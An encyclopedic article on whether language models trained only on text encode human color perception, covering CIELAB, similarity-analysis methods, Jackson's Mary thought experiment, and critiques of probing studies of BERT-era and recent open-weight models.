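# Perceptual color structure in language models trained only on text

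## Color spaces, text-only models and the case of Mary

Perceptual color structure is the pattern of similarities and differences among colors as people see them. For example, orange looks closer to red than to blue. Together, such comparisons define an arrangement of colors that people with normal color vision largely share. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reproduce part of this arrangement, and some do so after training only on text. This raises the questions of how much a system can learn about color from text alone and what kind of knowledge that would be.

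Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, imagine explorers who land on a distant planet to study how its inhabitants perceive the world. The inhabitants are long gone, and the explorers must recover what they can of that perceptual world from a huge archive of text. Language models allow a version of this experiment on humans, because their training text is a large archive of human writing. If a model trained only on text has the structure of human color perception, the text must have carried that structure, so the model sets a lower bound on what the archive contains. Failure is harder to interpret because, as Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, the information might be missing from the text, or the model and its training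 method might be unable to extract it.

The kind of knowledge a text-only model would have about color is a philosophical question. The closest precedent in philosophy is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who learns all about color without ever having seen any.

### Hue, lightness and saturation

Hue is one of three attributes that together describe most of what people notice about the color of a surface. It separates red from green and yellow from blue. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which sets standards for light and color, defines hue by an area's similarity to red, yellow, green or blue, or to a combination of two neighbors among them, with the four arranged in a closed ring. Orange falls between red and yellow, and purple falls between blue and red. The ring reflects how people perceive color more than the physical properties of light. Visible wavelengths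 run along a line from short to long, but violet and red look somewhat alike even though they are at opposite ends.

Lightness is how light or dark a surface looks beside a white surface under the same illumination. Navy and sky blue have roughly the same hue but differ greatly in lightness. Saturation is the strength of a color, or how far it is from a gray of the same lightness. A ripe tomato is more saturated than a faded brick. Color scientists distinguish saturation from chroma and colorfulness, but the everyday sense is enough for most purposes. CIE also notes that the color a person sees depends on the area's surroundings, how the person's eyes have adapted and what the person has been looking at. A patch of paint therefore has a definite place among the colors only under fixed viewing conditions.

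### From similarity ratings to a map

Researchers can also reach this arrangement without mentioning hue or lightness, by asking people how similar colors look. For example, volunteers might see 14 colors two at a time and rate each pair from 0 (completely different) to 1 (the same). The average ratings for the 91 pairs fill a table with one row and one column per color.

Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into a map. In a common version, a computer scatters 14 points on a plane, measures the distances between them and compares these with the ratings, since similar colors should lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. It then shifts the points to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until no small shift helps. Researchers choose the number of dimensions, and usually look for the smallest number that fits well, because more dimensions always allow at least as good a fit.

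Marjieh and colleagues reused a classic set of human ratings for 14 colors, with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometers. The familiar map for colors like these is the color wheel, in which the line of wavelengths curves around so that violet lies near red. The mapping procedure produces this circle from the ratings alone, without wavelengths or color names.

A road atlas's table of distances between cities could be used to draw a map of the country in the same way, but rotating or mirroring the map would leave every distance unchanged. Similarity ratings likewise determine where colors sit relative to one another, but not how the color wheel is rotated or whether it is mirrored.

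*The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (Bujack, Stark and colleagues, 2025) derives formal definitions of hue, saturation and lightness from perceived similarity alone. It identifies the gray at each lightness, for example, as the color of that lightness closest to black. If similarities are enough to recover all three attributes, a system that represented the similarities correctly would have much of what a description of color requires, whatever else it lacked.

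### CIELAB and the distance between colors

Collecting ratings for every pair of colors is impractical, so researchers often use an existing color space. The most common is CIELAB, which the CIE introduced in 1976. Earlier systems described a color by three numbers, X, Y and Z, calculated from the spectrum of the light so that two lights with the same numbers match for a standard observer. These numbers predict matches well, but according to ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2019), equal distances in the older spaces do not correspond to equally perceptible differences.

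CIELAB stretches and compresses the older space to correct for this. It first divides X, Y and Z by the values for a chosen white and takes the cube root of each ratio, except for very dark colors, where a straight line replaces the cube root. With p, q and r standing for the three results, the coordinates, which specialists write with asterisks, are:

L = 116q − 16

a = 500(p − q)

b = 200(q − r)

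L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The formula uses a cube root because perceived lightness does not grow in proportion to the amount of light. A gray card that reflects 18 percent of the light gets an L of about 49. For a neutral gray the three ratios are equal, so the subtractions give zero for both a and b. The a axis runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the b axis runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

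In this space, lightness is height, hue is approximately the angle around the vertical gray axis, and the strength of a color corresponds to its distance from that axis. CIE (2020) calculates the angle from the ratio of b to a.

The difference between two colors, written ΔE, is the straight-line distance between their points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in L, a and b. For example, colors at (60, 30, 20) and (62, 33, 14) differ by 2, 3 and 6 in the three coordinates. The squares add up to 49, so the distance is 7. Interpreting this distance requires the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference an observer can detect. The documentation of Colour, a software library for color science, gives it as 2.3 units. On the documentation's scale, observers do not notice a difference below 1 and see two different colors above 5, so the pair in the example should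 be easy to tell apart.

The CIE defines CIELAB as "approximately uniform". In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest color differences that eight people could detect. The original CIELAB distance formula matched these measurements poorly, and later formulas matched them much better. A language model's color structure may therefore differ from CIELAB and still match human perception.

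### How a color word becomes a vector

A language model learns by predicting missing words in text. It assigns a probability to each candidate word, and a training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the author wrote more probable. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text.

The training task varies by model. Models in OpenAI's GPT family predict the next word. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its successor RoBERTa fill in words that the training program has masked within a passage. ELECTRA, from the same generation, learns to judge whether each word in a passage is the original or a substitute. All of these models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. None of the tasks refers to how colors look. Color matters only when it helps the model guess correctly, as it does when the gap follows "the tomatoes were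 ripe and".

A model has to encode words as numbers. The simplest encoding is a list of statistics. For one of their baselines, Abdou and colleagues represented each color term by how strongly it tends to occur near each of the other words in the vocabulary, counting only words within one, two or three positions. Such a list is a vector, and two words that tend to occur near the same words have similar vectors.

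The vectors inside a language model are shorter, and no single number in them has an obvious meaning. The model starts with a stored vector for each token and passes it through a series of layers, each of which modifies the vector according to the surrounding words. The large version of BERT has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token. "Orange" therefore has a somewhat different vector next to "juice" than next to "paint", and a researcher who wants a single representation of the color has to deal with this variation. In one set-up, Abdou and colleagues placed every color term in the same 366 sentences, which combined simple frames (such as an object followed by "is" and the color) with a list of things that come in many colors. They then averaged each term's vectors at each layer.

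Abdou and colleagues measured the similarity of two such vectors with the ordinary correlation coefficient, which approaches 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall together and is near 0 when they are unrelated. Doing this for every pair of color terms produces a table of similarities in the same form as the table of human ratings. The model's vectors have 1,024 dimensions and CIELAB has three, but the tables built from them have the same rows and columns. The model's alignment with color space is the degree to which these two tables match.

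Researchers can also study a model's color structure without examining its vectors. Marjieh and colleagues gave models the codes for two colors and asked for a similarity rating between 0 and 1, much as a psychologist would ask a volunteer. This works even when a company keeps its model's internal numbers private. But the model's written rating may draw on different information than its representation of a color word at some middle layer does.

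### Which models count as text-only

A text-only model is trained on text, with no images, video or other sensor data. A model trained partly on photographs is not text-only, even if researchers question it only in writing.

The leading models of 2026 accept images as well as text, so a good judgment about color from one of them might rest on pictures rather than text alone. GPT-4, which appears in several of the best-known experiments, is harder to classify because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Marjieh and colleagues describe it as trained on both text and images, but acknowledge a debate over whether its training set included images. To look for signs that images had helped, they compared GPT-4 with earlier models. Its correlation with human ratings exceeded the earlier models' average by 0.15 for colors and by 0.16 for both musical pitch and taste. Pictures should not help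 with pitch or taste, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to richer training text. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because GPT-4 differs from its predecessors in several ways at once, and similar gains in different senses could have different causes.

The clean evidence therefore comes from models trained only on text, such as BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and GPT-3. Some newer text-only models also have open weights, which anyone can download. Researchers can then examine the vectors at every layer instead of relying on the model's answers.

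A language model trained only on text can still learn about color science. Sighted people wrote most of the training text, and the web has many paint catalogs, style sheets with color codes and textbook explanations of CIELAB. The training text therefore already reflects human vision. It is unclear how much of what people learn by seeing can be learned from what they write.

### Mary in the black-and-white room

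Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined an extreme case of learning about color at second hand. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She specializes in the neurophysiology of vision and acquires all the physical information about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky, including which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina and how this leads, through the nervous system, to someone saying "The sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she left the room or received a color monitor, such as what it is like to see red, which philosophers call phenomenal knowledge. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that there is more to know than that, and that physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical,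 is false.

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, restated the argument to block some misunderstandings. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical about other people. She does not know everything about them, because she learns something about them on her release. So there are truths about people that the physical account misses. The missing knowledge concerns other people's experiences, which had a feature "conspicuous to them but until now hidden from her". The argument does not depend on whether she could have imagined red, and Jackson held that better logic would not have let her work out what she was missing. He admitted that he could not prove his premises, only that they were highly plausible. By the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, he had embraced physicalism and rejected the argument, although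 other philosophers still defend it.

In his 1986 paper, Jackson made a concession that bears directly on language models. The philosopher Paul Churchland had objected that the argument would refute Jackson's own view along with physicalism, because Mary would learn just as much on her release if her lectures had covered nonphysical qualities too. Jackson replied that such lectures could not tell her everything about these qualities, though they could tell her that the quality people call "yellow" is nearly as different from the one they call "blue" as white is from black. Even while arguing against physicalism, then, he accepted that Mary could learn at least some color structure from lectures, but not how the colors look. The parallel with a text-only model is loose, since Mary has working eyes, a lifetime of seeing grays and a finished science of vision, and the model has none of these.

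The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to Jackson in 1991 with a different ending to the story, in which Mary's captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first colored object she sees. She spots the trick at once. In Dennett's view, someone who really knew everything physical about color would already know how blue things would affect her.

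## The first direct test: color words in BERT-era models against CIELAB

Some early studies found that word vectors learned from text captured perceptual information poorly. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, used word vectors for about 600 familiar things to predict the features that volunteers had listed for them, such as "has whiskers" or "is juicy". They trained a separate simple classifier for each feature. In two of the three sets of vectors, the classifiers did worse on perceptual features than on features that describe what something is or what it is for, such as "is a tool". In the third set, the difference was not statistically clear. Encyclopedic features, a mixed category that includes "is collectable", scored lowest in all three sets, though. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018)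 also reports that word vectors are less likely to encode perceptual information than social or cognitive information.

These studies tested whether the vector for an object's name encodes facts about the object. Color structure is separate, because a set of vectors might fail to encode that bananas are yellow and still place "yellow" nearer to "orange" than to "blue". In 2021, Abdou and colleagues tested for this structure by comparing three language models' representations of color words with CIELAB.

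### From 330 paint chips to 18 words

To compare a word with a color space, researchers need to know where the word belongs in it. Abdou and colleagues took this information from the Color Lexicon of American English, for which 51 speakers each named the same 330 color chips in their own words. The chips come from the Munsell chart, a standard set of color samples covering the range of hues at different levels of lightness.

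The speakers used 122 different one-word terms. Abdou and colleagues dropped every term that appeared fewer than 100 times, including "seafoam" and "puke". The remaining 18 were the basic terms, such as "red" and "blue", and other common ones, such as "turquoise" and "maroon". For each term, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips that speakers had given that name, so the point for "green" lies near the middle of the greens. With only 18 such points, the experiment tests the broad layout of color space but provides little evidence about fine shades.

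Abdou and colleagues gave BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA each color term in three ways: alone, in randomly chosen sentences that contained it, and in the controlled set of 366 sentences described earlier. They also tested vectors from two simpler sources, co-occurrence statistics for words up to three positions away and fastText, an older method that learns one vector for each word and uses it in every sentence. These baselines indicate how much of any result depends on a full language model.

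### Comparing two tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model's table of similarities with the table from CIELAB by asking whether the two put the pairs of colors in the same order. A small example shows how this works. Red, orange, yellow and blue form six pairs. Suppose that CIELAB and a model rank these pairs as follows, from most similar (1) to least similar (6):

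| Pair | Rank in CIELAB | Rank in the model |
|---|---|---|
| orange–yellow | 1 | 3 |
| red–orange | 2 | 4 |
| red–yellow | 3 | 2 |
| red–blue | 4 | 1 |
| orange–blue | 5 | 6 |
| yellow–blue | 6 | 5 |

This imaginary model treats red and blue as the most similar pair. That would be an understandable mistake for a system that learns from text, where both words often describe flags, sports teams and political parties.

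The next step is to compare each row with every other row, which makes 15 comparisons. CIELAB puts orange–yellow ahead of red–orange and so does the model, so the two agree. CIELAB puts red–yellow ahead of red–blue and the model does the reverse, so they disagree. There are 9 agreements and 6 disagreements in all. Kendall's tau, the correlation coefficient that Abdou and colleagues used, is the difference between these counts divided by the number of comparisons:

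tau = (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.2

Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the share of comparisons that agree is (1 + tau) / 2, which is 60 percent here.

The experiment used 18 color terms, which form 153 pairs. Abdou and colleagues converted the CIELAB distance d between two terms into a similarity with the formula exp(−0.001 × d²). A distance of 10 gives a similarity of 0.90, and a distance of 50 gives 0.08. The formula reflects the idea that beyond a certain distance, two colors look different no matter how much farther apart they are. The conversion does not affect tau, which depends only on order.

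Each model has many layers and so many possible scores. These are the values of tau at the best layer:

| Model | Term alone | Random sentences | Controlled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| ELECTRA | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A tau of 0.24 means that the model and CIELAB put about 62 percent of comparisons in the same order, against 50 percent by chance. Across all the tests with sentences, the figure ranges from about 60 to 63 percent. The match is weak but unlikely to be due to chance, since none of the correlations was statistically significant when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the CIELAB points among the color terms.

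RoBERTa's 0.33 for terms on their own, or about two thirds of comparisons, is the highest score but also one of the least reliable. RoBERTa's average across layers in this setting was only 0.02, and the scores varied widely from layer to layer, so choosing the best layer partly rewards luck. Abdou and colleagues point out that the models had probably never encountered a color word in isolation. With sentences, the average across layers rose to between 0.14 and 0.20, so most layers showed some alignment. (Later studies look more closely at how alignment changes from layer to layer.)

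The alignment comes from broad neighborhoods. In both CIELAB and BERT, the nearest neighbors of violet include purple, lavender, pink and orange, and the terms farthest from it include aqua, olive, black and gray. Within a neighborhood, the models did not consistently order the colors correctly.

The FastText baseline scored 0.23, about the same as the language models. Most of the color structure that RSA detects in these models is also available to FastText, a much simpler method that ignores sentence context. The co-occurrence baselines scored between 0.11 and 0.17, and only the score for the version that counted words up to three positions away was statistically significant.

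A low tau does not necessarily mean that a model lacks color structure. One reason is that CIELAB is an imperfect measure of perceived color similarity. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) used only the pattern of distances to match the colors in CIELAB to those in a table of human similarity judgments. It matched about 4 percent of the colors correctly, compared with 1 percent by chance.

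RSA also gives equal weight to every number in a vector. The 1,024 numbers that BERT uses for "red" encode its part of speech, how common it is and its links to anger and communism, as well as any color information. If only a few of the numbers concern color, RSA could miss them. Abdou and colleagues therefore used another test that can pick out the relevant numbers.

### Predicting a chip's color from its names

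The other test fits a linear mapping from vectors to colors. It predicts L by multiplying each of a vector's 1,024 numbers by a weight and adding up the results, then predicts a and b the same way with different weights. A penalty discourages large weights, to limit overfitting. The weights are fitted on five sixths of the chips and used to predict the colors of the remaining sixth, and this is repeated until every chip has a prediction.

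The test requires a vector for each chip, but language models only have vectors for words. Abdou and colleagues therefore represented each chip by a weighted average of the vectors for the color words speakers used to name it. If 40 speakers call a chip "green" and 11 call it "turquoise", its vector is 40/51 of the vector for "green" plus 11/51 of the vector for "turquoise".

They measured success by the share of the variation in CIELAB coordinates that the mapping explained, minus the share it explained after they randomly swapped the chips' colors. This difference, called selectivity, is meant to show how much of the mapping's success comes from the vectors rather than from memorization. The best layers scored between 0.74 and 0.78, and the baselines between 0.70 and 0.72.

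These scores look much more impressive than the RSA results, but they may partly reflect how people name colors rather than what the language model learned. Each chip's vector combines information from the model with the names given by 51 people who looked at the chips. Those names alone can identify a color fairly well. For example, a chip that speakers call "green" 40 times and "turquoise" 11 times is probably a slightly bluish green. This objection is an inference from the method, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

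Random word vectors could carry much the same information about the chips as BERT's do. Suppose 18 random vectors of 1,024 numbers each replaced the model's 18 word vectors. They would almost certainly be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. We could then undo the averaging and recover exactly what share of speakers used each name for each chip. In matrix form, let P be the table of naming shares (330 chips by 18 terms) and E the table of word vectors (18 terms by 1,024 numbers). The chip vectors are then PE. If the rows of E are independent, there is a matrix F for which EF is the identity matrix, so PEF = P. Any linear prediction of color from the naming shares, PB, is therefore also a linear prediction from the chip vectors, with weights FB.

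Swapping the colors of the chips does not address this, because it breaks the connection between the chips and their names along with everything else. Even random vectors would therefore have high selectivity. A better control would keep the naming data and give each color term a random vector. *Probing Across Time* (2021), a study of what RoBERTa learns at different stages of training, includes a similar baseline with one random vector for each word type. *Probing with Noise* (2022) also describes training on random vectors to measure how well a classifier can do when the vectors contain no information.

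Some of Abdou and colleagues' own results support the objection. When the models received color terms without a sentence, the average tau across layers was only 0.01 or 0.02, but the average selectivity for BERT and RoBERTa was still 0.73. A mapping that depended mainly on the models' color structure should have done worse here, because that structure had nearly disappeared from the similarities. Abdou and colleagues also found that 30 to 40 of the numbers in a vector were enough to explain about 70 percent of the variation in color. The naming data could produce a similar result even if the models did not store color in a small part of the vector, because 18 random word vectors would usually remain independent with only 18 of their numbers.

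The objection has limits. The penalty on large weights makes some sets of vectors easier to use than others, even if all of them contain the naming shares. This may be why ELECTRA's average selectivity without sentences was lower, at 0.64. The language models also beat the baselines by a few hundredths in the controlled sentences, which could reflect real color structure. It is unclear how much of the score would remain after subtracting the score of random word vectors.

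Huh and colleagues (2024) made a related criticism in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, when they repeated part of the work. They avoided regression because it "distorts distances and easily overfits with only 20 samples". (The same filter gave them 20 color terms instead of 18.) The original mapping used 330 chips, but their vectors are all mixtures of 18 word vectors, so it had far fewer than 330 independent examples. Huh and colleagues also worried about the objects in the controlled sentences, because an object that comes in many colors may still be more common in some colors than in others. They instead used three neutral phrases, such as "This color is" followed by the term, and used multidimensional scaling to map the similarities. RoBERTa's map looked roughly like CIELAB. This supports the RSA result without relying on the linear mapping, although the comparison is visual.

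A linear mapping that passed the random-vector test would show that color information is present in a form that is easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. The researchers fit the mapping's weights, and the language model never does that calculation. Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *A framework for auditing grounding claims*, treat a readout that researchers add for an evaluation as part of the measuring instrument, not the system under test. Showing that the model relies on the information would take other evidence, such as whether its predictions about color change when researchers alter the relevant part of the vector.

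The RSA result is therefore the stronger evidence, even though its numbers are less striking. Later papers often cite both results together. For example, *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), a study of vision models, says the two methods together show that text-only models encode aspects of CIELAB. It also notes that researchers who study how well models match people prefer several complementary measures to a single score.

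### Which models and color words align best

Abdou and colleagues also tested four smaller versions of BERT. The best tau was 0.08 for the smallest, about 0.1 for the next two and 0.16 for the largest of the four, compared with 0.24 for the full-size model. Larger models generally had more color structure, although the third smallest scored slightly below the second. Selectivity rose only from 0.73 to 0.76, which is another sign that the linear mapping depends heavily on something other than the model.

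The models' representations of warm colors, such as red, orange and yellow, aligned better with CIELAB than those of cool colors, such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues connect this to a 2017 finding by Edward Gibson and colleagues that people communicate more efficiently about warm colors across many languages. Gibson's group suggested that the things people want to talk about tend to have warm colors, while backgrounds such as sky and grass tend to have cool ones. Abdou and colleagues conjecture that this difference in communication is reflected in text and then in the models trained on it.

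Disagreement among speakers about color names may explain part of the difference. If speakers agree less about what to call a chip, its name and its averaged vector carry less information about its color. Abdou and colleagues found that the linear mapping made worse predictions for chips with less informative names, although the correlation was weak (0.12 to 0.17). But the RSA scores for individual terms, which do not use averaged chip vectors, also tended to be higher for warm colors, so naming is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

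To find out which uses of a color term go with better alignment, the researchers analyzed how each term appears in a large collection of web text. Terms that modify a wide variety of other words, and that appear in more varied grammatical roles, had higher RSA scores. So did terms that more often appear as adjectives attached directly to a noun, as in "a red car". Terms that appear more often in statements such as "the banana is yellow" were no better aligned, even though such statements seem like the most explicit information about color in text.

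Abdou and colleagues also report that terms that often occur in fixed phrases are less aligned. This makes sense, since phrases like "Red Army" and "Black Death" give little information about how red or black looks. However, the paper describes higher values on its measure as meaning that a term appears with more varied words, then reports a negative relationship with alignment, which would suggest that terms in fixed phrases are better aligned. The results on grammatical variety fit the authors' interpretation, so they may have reversed the scale. These patterns are all tentative because they rest on only 18 terms, and none shows that a particular kind of usage causes better alignment.

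Preliminary tests showed no major differences between the text-only models and two models also trained on images or video, VisualBERT and VideoBERT. The paper gives no scores for this comparison. Pictures may have added little to what these early models learned about color words, or the tests may have been too coarse to detect an improvement.

### Longer and stranger color names

The 18 terms are about the easiest color language to handle, but people also describe colors with phrases such as "dark apple" or "mysterious skyscape". In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023) collected 953,522 English descriptions from ColorNames, a website where anyone can name a color. They compared the descriptions' vectors in BERT, RoBERTa and another language model, T5, with the colors users had attached to them.

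Alignment was generally low, and it fell as the descriptions became more subjective. fastText did comparatively well, as in the 2021 study. When Loyola and colleagues fitted a linear mapping to BERT's vectors, it scored 0.40 for descriptions with a color word and 0.38 for those without. These scores are not directly comparable with selectivity, but the test avoids the main problem with the earlier mapping. Each description has its own vector from the model, so the new mapping cannot score well by reconstructing how 51 people named a chip.

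Loyola and colleagues conclude that models may need something beyond text to handle abstract and subjective color language. The evidence for this is limited because they did not measure how well people do at the same task. A person who had never seen the website would also struggle to guess which color someone called "mysterious skyscape", so a low score may be due more to the name than to the model. Their automatic measure of subjectivity is also crude, since it gives the maximum score to "mathematically perfect purple", which identifies a color fairly clearly.

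A color word makes a much larger difference in more recent work by the same researchers. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models' alignment with CIELAB is still weak overall, but that its peak is three to four times higher for descriptions that include a basic color term than for those without one.

Loyola and colleagues also tested whether the 2023 models could compare two color descriptions. For example, a model had to fill in the missing word in a sentence comparing "rotten meat red" and "ripe red pepper", where the right answer was "darker". The prompt included several completed examples, and there were 81 possible comparatives. Each answer was scored as 1 divided by the correct word's rank among the model's guesses, so the model scored 1 if the correct word was its first guess and 0.5 if it was its second. These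 scores were then averaged.

The models did well at this, even with highly subjective descriptions. In a sample of yellows named after taxis, bananas and the sun, the score was 0.68, which means the correct word was typically near the top of the list, but alignment with color space was only 0.45. A few comparatives such as "darker" and "lighter" may account for many of the answers, so a model might do fairly well by repeating common ones from the prompt. If that is not the whole explanation, the models can correctly compare some colors even where a linear mapping locates them poorly in CIELAB.

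## Where color structure appears inside recent models

The language models in the 2021 study each had a few hundred million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Many recent open-weight models have billions. Researchers have since looked for color structure in these larger models, often layer by layer. Some found a recognizable color wheel, and others found only a weak match with CIELAB.

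### A loop of color names

One of the clearest examples of color structure comes from a text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a single vector so that, for example, a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) gave one of OpenAI's embedding models a list of English color names, each placed in the same short text about the color of an object. The model returned a vector of 3,072 numbers for each name. To plot these vectors, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and kept three of these directions.

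The names lay roughly on a loop in the order of the color wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red.

Before making this plot, Modell and colleagues filtered the color names, which came from a survey by the webcomic xkcd. They removed colors with saturation below 0.4 or brightness above 0.8, names that did not obviously refer to a color (such as those of fruits and gemstones), and some other outliers. The remaining colors differed mainly in hue. Grayish colors would have filled in the middle of the wheel, so removing them makes a loop easier to see. But the limits on saturation and brightness don't depend on hue, so they are unlikely to have created the hue order.

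Colors can be in the right order around a loop without being correctly spaced. To test the spacing, Modell and colleagues linked each color's vector to its nearest neighbors and measured the shortest route between every two colors along these links. If the loop has the same proportions as the color wheel, longer routes should correspond to larger differences in hue angle. They found this only "weakly plausible" for colors. The fit was much better for dates of the year, with a correlation of 0.97. The loop is therefore better evidence that the model encodes the order of hues than that it encodes how different they look.

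OpenAI provides only the final vector, so this experiment cannot show how the loop develops inside the model. OpenAI also has not published the model's training data, so it is hard to confirm that the model was trained only on text.

### A color circle that fades

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, examined every layer of four open-weight models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B. Their prompts gave a color as a hex code, as in "The description of color given as #9B081A". At each layer, they recorded the vector for the last token. In these models, each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the entire code.

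Singh and Chopra compared the models with human similarity ratings for 14 colors that Marjieh and colleagues had compiled. They used RSA and Procrustes analysis, which takes two-dimensional maps of the human and model similarities, rotates or flips one to fit the other as closely as possible, and scores the remaining mismatch.

At the layer of Llama-3-8B that best matches human color structure, the colors form a clear circle that resembles the human one. The earliest layers have only fragments of this structure. Alignment peaks in the early-to-middle layers and then fades toward the output. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B follow the same pattern. Qwen-3-4B does too, except that its alignment recovers briefly in the later layers before falling again. Emotion structure, by contrast, stays fairly stable through the later layers.

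The early rise partly results from the method. Models usually split a hex code into several tokens. At the input, the vector for the last token encodes only the last fragment of the code, such as "1A", and the model needs some layers to combine the fragments. The absence of a circle in the first layers is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned about color. Tokenization does not explain why the circle later fades.

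Hex codes also help the models a good deal. The code #9B081A specifies the amounts of red, green and blue in the color, and the models' descriptions of it included "dark red", "maroon" and roughly correct percentages for all three. Vivid colors form a closed loop when plotted by these amounts, so a model that only decoded the digits might show something like a color circle even if it had learned nothing about which colors look alike. A useful control would test whether the model's similarities match human ratings better than simple distances between the red, green and blue values do.

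### Color descriptions in ten languages

Words don't give the model such numbers. In their 2026 study, Loyola and colleagues used 8,521 descriptions from a color-naming experiment in ten languages. Over half were in English, and most were practical, such as "dark green". They also used the names of 122 Munsell chips and 21,364 descriptions in six languages from the ColorNames website, which tend to be more creative, such as "garden's darkest night". They tested five text-only models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, along with PaliGemma2, which was trained on images and text.

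The vectors of all the tokens in each description were averaged at every layer, starting with layer 0, which contains the stored vectors before the model has processed them.

To compare these vectors with CIELAB, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). Like RSA, CKA compares two tables of similarities. Kendall's tau takes account only of the order of the pairs, while CKA also takes account of how large the similarities are. The calculation has four steps:

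1. Convert the distances in each table into similarities. A pair at distance d gets the similarity exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ is the median distance in that table. A pair at the median distance gets 0.61, and a pair twice as far apart gets 0.14.
2. Center each table. Subtract the average of the row and the average of the column from each entry, then add the average of the whole table. This removes differences that arise because some colors are similar to most of the others.
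3. Divide each entry by the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, so that both tables have the same overall size.
4. Multiply each entry in one table by the matching entry in the other, and add up the results.

The score is 1 if the centered tables are proportional to each other. If the tables are large and unrelated, it is usually close to 0.

Small tables behave differently, as an example with red, orange, blue and teal shows. Suppose that in the color space, red–orange and blue–teal have a similarity of 0.8, all other pairs have 0.1, and each color has a similarity of 1 with itself. Every row averages 0.5, so centering subtracts 0.5 from every entry. Now suppose that a model gives red–orange and blue–teal 0.5, red–blue and orange–teal 0.4, and the remaining pairs 0.1. Its rows also average 0.5. After centering, the entries are:

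| Entry | Color space | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Each color with itself | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| red–orange, blue–teal | 0.3 | 0 |
| red–blue, orange–teal | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| red–teal, orange–blue | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Each of these values appears four times in the full table. The products add up to 1.80, and the squared entries add up to 2.64 for the color space and 1.68 for the model:

CKA = 1.80 / √(2.64 × 1.68) = 0.85

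A score of 1.80 is high for a model that places red almost as close to blue as to orange. More than half of it comes from comparing each color with itself, which every model gets right. Even a model with no color structure, in which all four colors were equally different, would score 0.71.

This advantage shrinks as the number of colors grows, because the comparisons of colors with themselves make up less of the table. For example, the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.07 on a sample of up to 1,000 English descriptions, but 0.14 on average in samples of 122. Loyola and colleagues therefore used samples of 122 English descriptions when they compared descriptions with the Munsell chips. These are the average scores for the descriptions:

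| Model | Highest score | Layer with highest score | Score at final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | about 4, but variable | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |

Loyola and colleagues consider this alignment weak. The CKA scores are not comparable with the 2021 tau values, and they depend on the choice of σ. Earlier research also found that CKA can disagree with other similarity measures. Loyola and colleagues therefore use CKA mainly to compare layers.

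In all five models, alignment is lower at the final layer than at its peak. The researchers describe this pattern as a temporary "perceptual window" in the early-to-middle layers. But in three of the five models, the highest score in the size-matched samples is at layer 0, before the model has done any processing.

### What repeated words can explain

In all five models, descriptions with a basic color term had much higher peaks than other descriptions. The peaks were 0.36 and 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, and 0.40 and 0.10 in Gemma-2-9B. Loyola and colleagues suggest that perceptual structure appears mainly when the language explicitly refers to a standard color category.

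Repeated words may be a simpler explanation. At layer 0, the vector for a description is the average of its tokens' stored vectors. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word, so their averages would be similar even if the vector for "green" were a list of random numbers. People also use the two phrases for similar colors, so repeated words can produce alignment with CIELAB even in a model with no information about color. They are especially common in descriptions with basic color terms.

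Repeated words might explain the scores, an objection similar to the one against the 2021 linear mapping. A similar control would test this by giving each token a random vector and reusing that vector every time the token appears. Loyola and colleagues report scores near zero for random and shuffled baselines, but these rule out repeated words as the explanation only if each word kept the same vector throughout.

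Repeated words might also account for part of the decline. In later layers, the vector for "green" depends more on the words before it, so two descriptions that share the word may have less similar vectors.

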